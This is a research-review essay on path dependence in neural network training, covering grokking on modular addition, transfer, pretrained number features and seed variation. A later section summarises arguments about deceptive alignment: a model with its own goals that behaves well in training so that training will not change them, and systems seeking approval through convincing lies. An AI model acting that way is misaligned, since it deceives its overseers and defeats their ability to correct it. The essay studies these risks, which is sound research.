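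The theorem shows that a small solution exists, not that training finds it. Huang and Li's experiments provide indirect evidence that it does. They trained networks on sums of 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 13 or 19 numbers and tested them on sums of up to 811. Given enough training data, sine networks were almost perfect on the longer sums, while ReLU networks struggled even on the lengths they were trained on and fell to chance on much longer ones.

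Their ReLU networks can't be right at every length. The input is a list of how often each number occurs, so going from two 1s to three 1s multiplies it by 1.5. Because the networks have no biases, all the logits also grow by a factor of 1.5, and the prediction stays the same. But the correct answer changes from 2 to 3. The activation function thus determines which solutions are possible here, so the difference in outcome isn't evidence of path dependence.

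In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learned an activation function for each task instead of choosing one by hand. They represented the function as a curve with about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a new network with the function held fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve accuracy on held-out examples. For modular addition, this produced sine-like curves whose frequency varied with the modulus.

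Networks with a learned activation function generalized about ten times as fast as ReLU networks on addition mod 27, with almost no grokking delay. Some later lost held-out accuracy, whereas ReLU networks that had grokked kept theirs. Teney and colleagues measured accuracy and speed but did not reverse-engineer the circuits. The learned function's sine-like shape makes a computation like Huang and Li's plausible, but the function could also have made it easier for the networks to build one of the familiar algorithms.

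Their image experiment gives clearer evidence that an activation function can change what a network relies on. Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and either was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied only on the digit. An activation function optimized for the photographs shifted the networks toward using them. With long enough training, however, the networks relied mainly on the simpler feature, so the preference worked best when training stopped early.

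Faster grokking does not by itself show that a network has learned a new solution. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) changed where a one-layer transformer applies layer normalization. Networks with normalization just before the layer of neurons generalized first, and networks with no normalization generalized last. Networks in all four arrangements of the main comparison developed periodic embeddings. This rules out a completely different representation, but not a switch between the clock and pizza algorithms.

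### A reward for the clock or the pizza

No one seems to have published an experiment that adds a loss term favoring the clock algorithm over the pizza algorithm, or the reverse. In the closest known experiments, Zhong and colleagues varied the attention rate and the width, both of which change the architecture.

Such a term would be difficult to design well. An experimenter could penalise variation in the correct logit with a − b, which is a sign of the pizza algorithm. But a pizza network could reduce this variation without changing its algorithm by adding doubled circles, as the networks of Yip and colleagues did. A penalty on gradient symmetricity would be harder to reduce without changing the algorithm, but it would need an architecture that can treat the two inputs differently. A third option is to reward or penalise differences between each neuron's two input phases, which would act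 more directly on the internal computation.

The term would also allow the sharper test of path dependence described in the first section. An experimenter could remove it once a network had grokked with one algorithm, continue training under the ordinary loss, and compare the result with a network that never had the term. The comparison would have to wait until the phases and scores had stopped changing. A network that is still changing after 30,000 epochs can look as if it has kept its old solution, as the slow reverse switch found by Sager and colleagues shows.

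## Changing the training path: grokked and steady runs, transfer and pretraining

Learning rules and penalties act during the final training. Experimenters can also keep that training fixed and vary what comes before it. They can start the same network from larger or smaller weights, train it on another operation first, give it an embedding from a different network, or begin with a language model pretrained on text. These experiments come close to the sharper test of path dependence, but several measured mainly accuracy and speed, so they don't show whether the networks ended with different solutions.

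### Grokked and steady runs

In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) made the same network learn modular addition either by grokking or by steady learning. They used perceptrons with one layer of 512 ReLU neurons and no trainable embedding, and trained them on 70% of the addition table for p = 113. They changed only w₀ between runs, a factor that multiplies all the random starting weights.

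Under their lenient definition, a run groks if the wait between fitting the training cells and generalizing is longer than the time it took to fit them. For example, a network that fits its training cells by epoch 20 groks if it generalizes at epoch 50, but learns steadily if it generalizes at epoch 35. Networks grokked when w₀ was above about 0.4, which includes the standard starting weights (w₀ = 1), and learned steadily below that.

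According to a common explanation of grokking, summarized in *Let Me Grok for You* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a network that starts with large random weights can fit its training cells while barely changing those weights. It uses random features at first and develops useful ones only later. Xu and colleagues doubt that this is the only cause, because their networks still grokked after they had carefully tuned the starting scale. However, they trained on only 25% of the table, and with so few cells a network may memorize first at any scale.

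Every run of Manning-Coe and colleagues on modular addition reached 100% accuracy, so the route didn't change the answers. To compare the features, they split each neuron's weights into sine and cosine components and computed a localization score:

(sum of the fourth powers of the components) / (sum of their squares)²

A neuron that spreads its weight evenly over n components scores 1/n, so one that uses the sine and cosine of a single frequency equally scores 1/2, and one that does this with two frequencies scores 1/4. The mean score was 0.43 for grokked networks and 0.53 for steady ones. Manning-Coe and colleagues conclude that both routes lead to the same features. I wouldn't read much into the gap of 0.1, because the score also depends on a neuron's phase. A neuron with a single frequency scores 1 if it is a pure cosine but 1/2 if it mixes sine and cosine equally.

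This comparison could hardly have revealed a change of algorithm, because clock and pizza networks both have neurons that specialize in one frequency and so would get similar scores. The choice of frequencies was also unlikely to change, since perceptrons without a trainable embedding tend to use all of them.

### Compressibility and the starting scale

The networks did differ in how many weights they needed. Manning-Coe and colleagues set a growing share of the smallest weights in each layer to zero and measured held-out accuracy at each step. If a is the average accuracy over all shares from 0 to 100%, the compressibility is

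c = 1 / (1 − a)

Suppose a network has perfect accuracy until it loses 80% of its weights, then gets everything wrong. Its average accuracy is 0.8 and its compressibility is 5, consistent with it needing a fifth of its weights.

Among the steady runs, smaller starting weights led to more compressible networks, and compressibility rose linearly with training loss. Among the grokked runs, the starting scale made no noticeable difference. The starting scale had a much larger effect when Manning-Coe and colleagues made weight decay ten times stronger. One group of networks then kept 95% accuracy with 5% of their weights, while networks whose starting weights were twice as large needed about 32%.

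The paper's appendices give reason to doubt that these are the same features in a smaller circuit. Localization fell as compressibility rose, by almost a factor of ten in the most compressed networks, and a further 30% increase in weight decay stopped the networks from learning. A localization score of about 0.05 corresponds to an even spread over 20 components, or about ten frequencies. With so few weights left, each neuron may have to carry several frequencies at once. Manning-Coe and colleagues suggest looking for this sharing, known as superposition, in future work. Until someone does, it is unclear whether the most compressed networks still compute the sum in the same way.

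The advantage of the steady runs and the difference in localization also disappeared when the batch size (the number of training cells per update) rose from 64 to 200. Larger batches make the updates less noisy, but also fewer. Over 1,000 epochs with 8,938 training cells, a network makes about 140,000 updates at a batch size of 64 and 45,000 at 200. Either the smaller batches' noise or their extra updates could therefore produce the compressible networks.

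On both routes, compressibility peaked soon after the network generalized, then fell as localization improved. The peak was 50% above the final level in steady runs and 67% above it in grokked runs. An experimenter who compared a network at its peak with one trained for longer could mistake a difference in timing for a difference between the routes.

In a conference abstract, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton present *Same features, different encodings* as a case study of path dependence. That description fits the difference in compressibility, since the networks had the same architecture and final training and differed only in their starting scale. But the runs on modular addition lasted 1,000 epochs with weak weight decay, and much longer training might still make the two kinds of network alike.

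### A task with two usable features

Manning-Coe and colleagues repeated the comparison on a task from physics. The input is a 16 × 16 grid of spins, each pointing up or down, from a simulation of the Ising model of magnetism. The network must decide whether the grid is in the ordered phase, in which spins tend to align, or the disordered phase. It can rely on either the energy, which is low when neighbouring spins agree, or the magnetization, the sum of all the spins.

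Usually both features give the right answer. They disagree when an ordered grid is split into two large blocks, one pointing up and one pointing down. Almost all neighbours point the same way, so the energy is low and correctly indicates order. But the two blocks cancel in the sum, so the magnetization wrongly indicates disorder. The training data included some of these grids, so networks could classify it more accurately by using the energy.

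According to the paper's main text, networks learned to use the energy in both grokked and steady runs, but the results for individual seeds are less uniform. In the steady runs, nearly every neuron in the last hidden layer followed the energy, whatever the seed. In three of the grokked runs, many neurons followed the magnetization instead. A network that relied on magnetization alone would misclassify the split grids, so this difference could affect its answers. Three seeds are too few to show that grokking causes the difference, but the result is a reason not to generalize from modular addition, where every correct method gives the same answer.

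The tasks also differed during the delay before generalization. In modular addition, localization improved while held-out accuracy stayed low, as in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, suggesting that early training was preparing the final features. In the Ising task, the neurons' correlation with the energy hardly changed, and training did little more than shrink the weights almost uniformly.

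### From addition to another operation

Sager and colleagues trained perceptrons on addition mod 31 and then on a second operation, with all weights free to change. After addition training, the networks had either the concentrated circuit that the standard rule produces, with about 85 nearly unused neurons, or the distributed circuit that credit equalization produces, with none. The table gives the number of epochs until held-out accuracy on the second operation reached 90%, averaged over five seeds. For the third column, they permanently removed the nearly unused neurons from the concentrated network before training it on the second operation.

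| New operation | From concentrated | Concentrated, unused neurons removed | From distributed | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a − b | 652 | 1,204 | 1,480 | 1,300 |
| a + b + 7 | 204 | 204 | 224 | 1,356 |
| a + b with the answers renamed | 560 | 452 | 464 | 1,308 |
| a × b | 1,940 | 2,324 | 1,988 | 1,148 |

A separate experiment with ten seeds gave similar times for subtraction: 640 epochs from the concentrated network, 1,540 from the distributed one and 1,410 from scratch.

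Addition helps with subtraction because both need the same waves. When a neuron multiplies a wave in a by a wave in b, or squares their sum, the result contains

cos(wa + φL) · cos(wb + φR) = ½ cos(w(a + b) + φL + φR) + ½ cos(w(a − b) + φL − φR)

An addition network uses the wave in a + b and cancels the one in a − b. To subtract, it has to combine its neurons differently. The nearly unused neurons seem to make this easier, since the network can use them without disturbing the others. Removing them closes about two thirds of the gap between the concentrated and distributed networks. They give no advantage on a + b + 7 or the renamed answers, where the network can keep its waves in a + b and change only how it reads them.

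Multiplication needs a different circle from the ones used for addition, which place the numbers in regular steps. For p = 7, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 before returning to 1. If we count positions from 0, multiplying two numbers adds their positions. For example, 2 is at position 2 and 6 is at position 3, and their product, 5, is at position 5.

Starting from a network trained on addition slowed the learning of multiplication from about 1,200 epochs to between 1,800 and 2,020, whichever source network Sager and colleagues used. They don't explain why, but one possibility is that random starting weights contain a little of every pattern, as in the lottery described earlier, and training on addition removes much of that variety.

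These times show that earlier training can help or hinder, but not that it changes the final solution. The best evidence on the solution comes from an experiment that varied the learning rule in the second stage as well. All the networks moved from addition to subtraction:

| Source circuit | Rule during second stage | Epochs to 90% | Participation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Standard | 580 | 0.62 |
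| Concentrated | Equalized | 1,000 | 0.99 |
| Distributed | Standard | 1,496 | 0.60 |
| Distributed | Equalized | 1,856 | 0.99 |

The size of the final circuit depended on the rule used in the second stage and hardly at all on the source. This is surprising because distributed networks that kept training on addition still had a participation of 0.72 after 30,000 epochs under the standard rule. Learning a new operation seems to break up the old circuit much more thoroughly than further training on the old operation does.

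Even the speed of learning a new task seems to depend on earlier training only through the circuit that training leaves behind. Sager and colleagues switched some networks to equalized credit after the networks had grokked addition. These took 1,052 epochs to learn subtraction, compared with 608 for networks that had kept the standard rule. Networks that reached a distributed circuit by another method, a separate weight decay for each neuron, adapted about as slowly.

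Sager and colleagues checked the algorithm only for addition, so a subtraction network may have kept the strongest frequencies of its source network or learned new ones. Comparing the frequencies before and after the second stage would show which. The experiment also can't show whether a network keeps its algorithm when the task changes, because both kinds of source network used the same clock-like algorithm. Testing that would require one group of networks that use the clock algorithm and another that use the pizza algorithm, all trained on the same second task in an architecture that can learn either.

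### Borrowing an embedding

A network can also start with only part of another network's solution. Xu and colleagues first tested how much the representation of the numbers matters. They trained perceptrons on a quarter of the table for p = 113 and represented the numbers in four ways:

- With a separate input for each number, the network grokked after a clear delay.
- With general-purpose vectors from an OpenAI text-embedding model, it also grokked after a clear delay.
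- With binary digits, it generalized gradually.
- With sines and cosines at a few frequencies, it fitted the training cells and generalized at the same time.

Much of the usual delay in these networks therefore seems to be the time it takes to find a useful representation.

Their method, GrokTransfer, gets that representation from a smaller network. Xu and colleagues train the small network until it begins to generalize, and copy its embedding into a matrix A with one row per number. The larger network's embedding is the product

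E = A · B

where B starts out random and converts the short vectors of the small network into the longer ones that the large network needs. Both matrices remain trainable.

The larger network then generalized with almost no delay. In one experiment, the source was a perceptron that had reached only 30% held-out accuracy, and the receiver was an eight-layer transformer. Training both took about 74 seconds of computing time, compared with 393 seconds for training the same transformer from scratch.

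The content of the copied embedding must matter, not just the product A · B, which could speed up learning by itself because it limits the embedding to fewer independent directions. Xu and colleagues copied embeddings from the small network at eight points between epochs 100 and 2,000. All the receiving networks had the same A · B structure, but those given embeddings from before the small network had grokked generalized poorly.

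The large network probably inherits frequencies from the small one, at least at the start. Each column of A · B is a mixture of the columns of A, so if the small network's embedding contained only waves of frequencies 3 and 8, the large network's embedding would begin with only those two. Other frequencies could still appear later, because A remains trainable. But Ding and colleagues found that the frequencies that start strongest are the most likely to survive, which would favour the inherited ones.

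Xu and colleagues measured accuracy and speed in these experiments, not frequencies, so it is only a prediction that the large network inherits the small one's frequencies. An easy test would be to train several small networks with different frequencies, copy each embedding into otherwise identical large networks, and compare the large networks' final frequencies. Even if the frequencies matched, that wouldn't show that the algorithm had transferred, since clock and pizza networks can begin with the same circular embeddings.

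The receiving network doesn't have to repeat the source network's mistakes. Xu and colleagues prove this for a simpler task with 80,000 inputs, where the answer is the product of the first two inputs, each +1 or −1, and the rest are weak noise. The task requires one neuron for each of the four combinations of signs, so a network with only three neurons can't exceed 75% accuracy. But those three neurons learn to ignore the noise and respond to the first two inputs. A larger network that uses them as a fixed embedding fits the training data and generalizes almost perfectly after a single training step. Three of the four neurons are enough to determine the values of both relevant inputs, so the larger network can construct the fourth.

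### Number features from pretraining

Pretraining a language model on text before training it on sums changes the path much more. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer transformer that OpenAI had trained on text. They trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. This is ordinary addition, without wrapping around, but the pretrained model still used waves.

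Some of these waves are slow and raise the scores of all numbers near the answer. Others repeat every 2, 2.5, 5 or 10 numbers. These periods all divide evenly into ten, so the waves carry information about the last digit. For 15 + 93, the slow waves raise the scores of numbers around 108, and the fast ones raise the scores of numbers that end in 8. If the slow waves narrow the answer to between 103 and 113, 108 is the only number in that range that ends in 8.

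Zhou and colleagues tested this account by removing either the slow or the fast waves from different parts of the network. With nothing removed, the network answered 99.7% of held-out questions correctly.

| Waves removed from | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Layers of neurons | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors also fit the account. Without fast waves in attention, the answers were off by less than 6. Without slow waves in the layers of neurons, they were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, though the last digit was usually right.

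When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on the addition questions from random weights, it reached 94.4% accuracy and showed no prominent fast waves. Its wrong answers were often off by one. It seems to have learned to estimate the size of the sum without working out the last digit separately. This comparison is the clearest case in this section of earlier training changing the steps of the computation as well as the answers.

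Much of the benefit of pretraining seems to come from the embedding. The 12-layer GPT-2-small reached only 54.0% accuracy when trained from random weights. When Zhou and colleagues gave it the pretrained number embeddings, kept them fixed, and started all other weights at random, accuracy rose to 100% with each of five seeds. The embeddings of the other pretrained models they examined contained similar waves.

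The choice between these frequencies is probably not random, unlike in modular addition with a prime p. Numbers in text are written in decimal, which presumably explains why waves that complete a whole number of cycles in ten are prominent in several models. Two language models could therefore share frequencies because they learned from similar text, even if their starting weights were unrelated.

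The comparison has some weaknesses as evidence of path dependence. Pretraining gave GPT-2-XL a huge amount of extra data about how people use numbers, so the two models differed in what they had seen as well as in the order. In the GPT-2-small experiment, the embedding was frozen, so it acted as a permanent part of the architecture rather than a starting point that later training could have erased. Zhou and colleagues report that training from scratch had converged, but networks that grok can improve on held-out sums after a long plateau, so more training might still have changed the result.

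Zhou and colleagues found waves in GPT-2-XL's embeddings and in each layer's contributions to the scores. Both the clock and the pizza algorithms would produce such waves, so the result also doesn't show that GPT-2-XL uses the clock. Telling the two algorithms apart would require measuring how the network combines the waves of 15 with those of 93.

Two other models, GPT-J and Phi-2, showed similar fast waves when they answered addition questions from a few examples, without further training. For closed models, Zhou and colleagues could only examine the mistakes. All of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's errors were multiples of 10, as were 87% of PaLM-2's. This is consistent with a model that uses fast waves to get the last digit right but gets the size of the sum wrong. But a model that added digit by digit and sometimes failed to carry would make the same errors.

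## From circuits to values: solutions that disagree on new inputs

Two networks that have both learned modular addition perfectly give the same answer to every possible input. Researchers who worry about the values of AI systems face a version of the problem in which the answers can differ. If developers train a system on tasks where they can check the results, one training run might produce a system that aims to help people, and another a system that aims only for their approval. The two systems behave alike as long as helping people is the best way to get their approval. They behave differently when a convincing lie would get more approval than the truth, and the training may never have included such a case.

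If several sets of values fit the same training behaviour, something other than that behaviour must determine which set an AI system acquires. Its earlier training is a plausible candidate, just as the starting weights help determine which frequencies a network uses for modular addition. This analogy doesn't assume that an AI system stores its values in a tidy circuit, or that values resemble frequencies in any other way.

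### Two pictures of training

In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) describe two extremes and are mostly agnostic about which is closer to the truth.

| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated training runs | can end in different solutions | end in much the same solution |
| Circuits that form early | survive to the end | often give way to better ones |
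| Inspecting a half-trained model | is a good guide to the final one | can mislead |
| Small differences in training method | can matter a great deal | hardly matter |
| Predicting the final model | requires following the order of learning | requires only comparing the possible solutions, for example by simplicity |

Neither high nor low path dependence is clearly safer. Under high path dependence, a developer who finds that a half-trained system answers honestly can expect the honesty to last. But a laboratory that copies the training method with small changes might get a system with different values. Under low path dependence, the copy would turn out much like the original, but if training tends to produce bad values, an early correction won't prevent them.

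Hebbar and Hubinger break path dependence into eight properties, including variation between runs, survival of early circuits and sensitivity to early interventions. They suspect that these properties tend to occur together, but say they have no proof. Modular addition gives some reason to doubt it. The frequencies vary from run to run, which is typical of high path dependence, but training also removes the memorizing circuit that formed first, which is typical of low path dependence.

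Commenters on the post disagreed about what counts as path dependence. One expected basically none in most current architectures. Another replied with the example of a small network that sorts points into two classes. After training with an L1 penalty for about 100 steps and then without it, the network drew a different boundary between the classes than one trained without the penalty from the start. It kept that boundary for at least 5,000 more steps. The first commenter accepted that such an intervention could redirect training but wouldn't call this path dependence, because the path makes no difference across ordinary training runs.

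The commenters are asking different questions, because a training method could give the same result from nearly every seed and still be easy to redirect on purpose. A laboratory might get a badly behaved system by bad luck if values vary between seeds, and it could steer a system toward better values if they respond to interventions. The demonstration with the L1 penalty is also weaker than it looks. The later training had no penalty, so there was little to move the network away from its boundary once it had fitted its data.

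Other commenters doubted that there is one answer for all of machine learning. One expected most of the path dependence that matters for safety to come from systems whose behaviour affects their own training data, as in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions. An agent that tries the left door first and finds a small reward may keep going left and never gather data about the right door. Networks that learn modular addition have no such feedback, because their training examples stay the same whatever they answer.

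### Deceptive alignment in both pictures

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, applies the two pictures to the danger of deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model has goals of its own and behaves well in training because it expects that training would change those goals if it behaved badly. Hubinger compares it with an internally aligned model, which has the intended goals directly, and a corrigibly aligned model, which aims to find out what its developers want and then do it. He assumes that all three behave perfectly in training, so their training behaviour cannot distinguish them.

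For high path dependence, Hubinger follows the route that training might take to each kind of model. Each route starts with rough substitutes for the intended goal. In one game that he mentions, the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the screen, and an agent trained to collect it learned to go right instead. From there, the routes differ:

- To reach internal alignment, training has to make the substitutes perfect before the model understands that it is in training. Hubinger thinks this order unlikely, because goals and understanding should improve together.
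- To reach corrigible alignment, training has to replace the substitutes with a reliable reference to what the developers want, which may take many small corrections.
- To reach deceptive alignment, training only has to make the substitutes long-term. A model that wants to go right forever, and knows that it is in training, can work out for itself that it should collect coins for now.

After the last of these changes, the model performs equally well whatever its long-term goal is, so training no longer corrects that goal. The model would then permanently keep the values it had at that moment, and those values would depend on its history.

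For low path dependence, Hubinger compares the finished models and ignores the path training took to reach them. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, even a very simple one, while the other two have to specify something complicated about what people want. A preference for simple solutions would therefore favour deception. A preference for fast computation would count against it, because a deceptive model has to do extra reasoning before it acts. Hubinger expects the preference for speed to be too weak to help, since developers build large models so that they can compute more.

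He concludes that training favours deception whether path dependence is high or low. In his argument, path dependence mainly affects the remedy. If it is high, developers could inspect a model's goals before it becomes deceptive and correct them while it has no reason to hide them. In the comments, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from deceptive alignment at about 60%, and asked readers not to take the number too seriously. A commenter who put the total risk from misaligned AI this century at perhaps 20% found his estimate implausible.

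The most detailed objection in the comments applies to both routes to a deceptive model. Making a goal long-term may not be a small change, since the model must first be able to plan that far ahead, and some goals only make sense within a single task. A model would also probably develop a detailed concept of what its developers want because that concept helped it choose actions. Its goals could then shift gradually toward the concept as the concept improved, so there would never be a large gap between the two for deception to close.

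The same commenter questioned the argument from simplicity, because a deceptive model needs to know what its developers want just as much as an aligned one does. Hubinger replied in the discussion of a later post that a deceptive model can work this out each time it runs and doesn't have to store it as a goal in its weights. The commenter eventually accepted this, but only for cases where path dependence is low and simplicity is all that matters.

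### The evidence for each picture

Hubinger's evidence for low path dependence includes grokking, in which he says networks converge on the exact algorithm whatever happened before. That fits the loss of memorization in modular addition, but not the lasting differences in which frequencies networks use. He also cites Mingard and colleagues, who compared two ways of finding a network that fits the data: ordinary training and drawing weights at random until some fit. Both produced particular solutions with similar probabilities, which suggests that the path training takes has little effect on which solution it reaches.

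As evidence for high path dependence, he cites reinforcement learning, where the same set-up can succeed in one run and fail in the next, and an experiment with 100 copies of one language model. He leaned slightly toward low path dependence in 2022.

One later comment on the post suggests that AI systems now start with tendencies absorbed from human writing on the internet, which developers then modify. That makes the first stage of training more important to the argument. The pretrained number features described in the previous section are a small example of how this stage can shape later solutions.

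### Two rules for one table

Hebbar and Hubinger define path dependence by a model's behaviour. Networks that are perfect at modular addition show no path dependence under that definition, which is the main weakness of the task as a model of values.

A small change to the task removes this weakness. Each symbol now stands for a number from 0 to 3 and a switch that is on or off. Rule X adds the two numbers mod 4. Rule Y does the same when the first symbol's switch is off, but when it is on, Rule Y subtracts the second number from the first, also mod 4. Under both rules, the answer's switch is on if exactly one of the input switches is on.

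The table has 8 × 8 = 64 cells. The rules agree on the 32 cells where the first switch is off. They also agree on 16 of the other 32, because adding and subtracting 0 give the same result, and so do adding and subtracting 2 mod 4. They disagree on the remaining 16. For example, if both numbers are 1 and the first switch is on, rule X gives 2 and rule Y gives 0. Training a network only on the 48 cells where the rules agree gives it no information about which rule is right.

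Replacing 4 with 48 gives a table about as large as the ones in earlier sections. The rules agree on 4,800 of its 9,216 cells and disagree on the other 4,416. A network might also fill in the missing cells with a pattern that matches neither rule.

### One hundred copies of BERT

Ordinary language data can also allow several solutions, even when no one designed it to. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. All the copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small output layer and the order of the training examples.

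The copies behaved almost identically on ordinary test sentences. Their accuracies were all between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on a diagnostic set of examples on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This usually works, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. The copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on examples that swap subject and object in this way, and from 5% to 55% across all the examples designed to defeat this shortcut. The copies were reasonably consistent on the five other main categories in the set.

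Guessing would give 50% on these examples, so even the best copies did only modestly better than chance. The result shows that copies with nearly identical ordinary scores relied on a shortcut to very different degrees, not that some understood grammar and others didn't.

There is some evidence that the copies nevertheless fall into distinct groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found essentially the same groups whether they divided the 100 copies by score on the word-overlap examples or by position in weight space. A path connects the weights of copies in the same group without a large rise in the loss, but the loss rises on the way from one group to another. This rise could keep a copy from changing groups during further training, like the barrier that can stop weight decay from replacing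 an established circuit.

Hubinger uses the BERT experiment as evidence for high path dependence. The experiment shows that small random differences can affect behaviour on new inputs, but it doesn't show that the resulting differences in behaviour would last through longer training. McCoy and colleagues trained for only three passes through the data, while a network takes thousands of passes to grok.

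The architecture also affects how much the seed matters. McCoy and colleagues mention earlier work that trained 100 copies each of six kinds of network on data that fitted two rules. Some kinds always learned the same rule, while copies of other kinds split between the two. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* reports a similar contrast with strings of brackets. A network can judge these by a counting rule, which requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or a nesting rule, which requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. The string ")(" satisfies only the counting rule. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, consistently learned the nesting rule, while transformers learned various rules depending on their seed and training settings.

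### Turning sentences into questions

The BERT experiment stopped early, so it can't show whether a network that first relies on a shortcut would later drop it. A task based on English questions gives better evidence. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, used training data that fit two rules for turning a statement into a question:

- The word-order rule moves the first helping verb to the front.
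- The sentence-structure rule moves the helping verb of the main clause to the front.

For "The dog will chase the cat that can climb", the sentence-structure rule and the word-order rule both give "Will the dog chase the cat that can climb?" They differ on "The dog that can swim will chase the cat". The sentence-structure rule correctly gives "Will the dog that can swim chase the cat?", while the word-order rule gives "Can the dog that swim will chase the cat?" The training set leaves out sentences like the second one, which make up the test on new inputs.

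Early experiments, such as those in Petty and Frank's *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021), suggested that transformers prefer the word-order rule. Murty, Sharma and colleagues found in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) that the earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. They trained transformers with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers on 100,000 examples for 300,000 steps, with ten seeds at each depth, and tested them on 10,000 of the sentences that separate the rules. They measured the share of questions that began with the right word.

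At the best depth, average accuracy on these sentences was below 40% when ordinary test accuracy levelled off, which is when earlier researchers had stopped training. By the end of training, it had risen to a little under 90%. On a related task, changing the tense of a verb, accuracy rose from under 50% to a little under 80%. Murty and colleagues call this late improvement structural grokking.

This looks like low path dependence, because the rule a network follows halfway through training can be a poor guide to the one it follows at the end. An evaluator who tested these networks when their ordinary scores stopped improving would have wrongly concluded that they had settled on a rule not based on sentence structure. A system's values could likewise change long after its measured performance has stopped changing, and the change might not be for the better.

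Most seeds at intermediate depths made the switch, passing 80%, but the shallowest and deepest networks rarely or never did. The experiment doesn't show whether the networks that failed were stuck with a different rule or only needed more time.

The size of the weights was also a poor guide to which networks would learn the sentence-structure rule. It grew during training at every depth, and shallow networks, which never learned the rule, ended with the largest weights after adjusting for depth. The networks whose internal computations most resembled a tree of nested phrases did best. So explaining grokking by total weight alone, which works fairly well for modular addition, doesn't carry over directly.

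### A third rule that passes the test

A good score on new inputs doesn't always show which rule the network learned. In the tense task, a network might have to change "The dogs near the tree barked" into the present. It produces "barks" if it matches the verb to the nearest noun, "tree", and "bark" if it finds the subject from the structure of the sentence. But it also produces "bark" if it matches the verb to the first noun, which is another word-order rule.

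Ahuja and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, suspected that some of their transformers had learned this third rule. They compared networks trained to predict every next word with networks trained only to turn an input sentence into an output sentence. Both groups scored similarly on the new sentences. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's internal activity, to identify words' grammatical categories. The probe was 99% accurate on the next-word networks and 50% accurate on the others.

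A probe shows what information a network contains, but not whether the network uses it. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that networks with similar scores solved the task in different ways. A test of values would have the same weakness if it separated only the two motives its designers had thought of.

Training on another task can also affect which rule a network prefers. McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained single networks on both questions and tense changes, with examples that revealed the sentence-structure rule for only one of the tasks. Examples from the question task helped with tense, but examples from the tense task did not help with questions. They attribute this to sentences in the question data whose subject and verb are far apart, which are directly useful for the tense task. The network may therefore have learned from relevant examples without acquiring a general preference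 for rules based on sentence structure.

### Installing a solution and testing whether it lasts

None of these experiments gives two groups of networks different starting solutions and then trains them identically, but Hubinger's *Sticky goals*, also from 2022, proposes one that comes closer. An agent in the building game Minecraft first learns to build houses out of diamonds in one area. It then trains to collect as many diamonds as possible while locked out of that area. In between, it can enter the area and act freely without reward. If it goes back to building houses, the original goal has survived and the agent has treated diamonds as a means to it. If it doesn't, training has probably replaced the goal.

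One commenter offered to bet at odds of 10 to 1 that the agent would mostly not build houses. Another pointed out that a negative result would be hard to interpret, since the second stage might erase everything learned in the first. The experiment would need separate evidence that something else, such as a skill, carries over.

A comparison of two groups can give a more precise answer. One group first learns solution X and the other solution Y. Both then train in exactly the same way, on data that fit both solutions equally well. Before and after this shared training, the experimenter tests them on inputs where X and Y disagree. Let x be the share of answers that follow X in the group that started with X, and y the share that follow X in the group that started with Y. The persistence ratio is

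R = (x after − y after) / (x before − y before)

A ratio near 1 means that the effect of history lasts, and a ratio near 0 means that the shared training erases it.

The two rules for tables with switches would suit this experiment. One group would train on the complete table for rule X and the other on the complete table for rule Y. Both would then continue on the 4,800 shared cells, and the test would use the 4,416 cells where the rules disagree. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

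| Steps of shared training | X answers in the group that started with X | X answers in the group that started with Y | Gap | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 4% | 92 points | 1 |
| 10,000 | 81% | 12% | 69 points | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 55% | 9% | 46 points | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 14% | 5% | 9 points | 0.10 |

After 100,000 steps, half of the original difference remains. By a million steps, most of it has disappeared, and both groups rarely follow X.

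The experimenter should report the share of answers that follow X for each network, not just the group average. If the average in the first group is 55%, every network might be giving a mixture of answers, or 11 of 20 networks might have kept X completely while nine lost it. In the second case, X would be stable in some networks, and it would be worth finding out how they differ from the rest.

The same ratio can be computed for internal properties. In the post-grokking switch by Sager and colleagues, the ratio for circuit participation was 0 when both groups continued with equalized credit, and about 0.29 and still falling when both continued under the standard rule. The ratio can therefore depend on the kind of training both groups share afterward.

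### Controls

The length of the shared training matters most. In the invented example, an experimenter who stopped after 100,000 steps would conclude that history has a large lasting effect, and one who stopped after a million would conclude the opposite. The experimenter should measure the ratio repeatedly and continue training until it has been stable for much longer than the networks originally took to learn X or Y. The question task shows that a plateau in ordinary accuracy isn't a safe stopping point.

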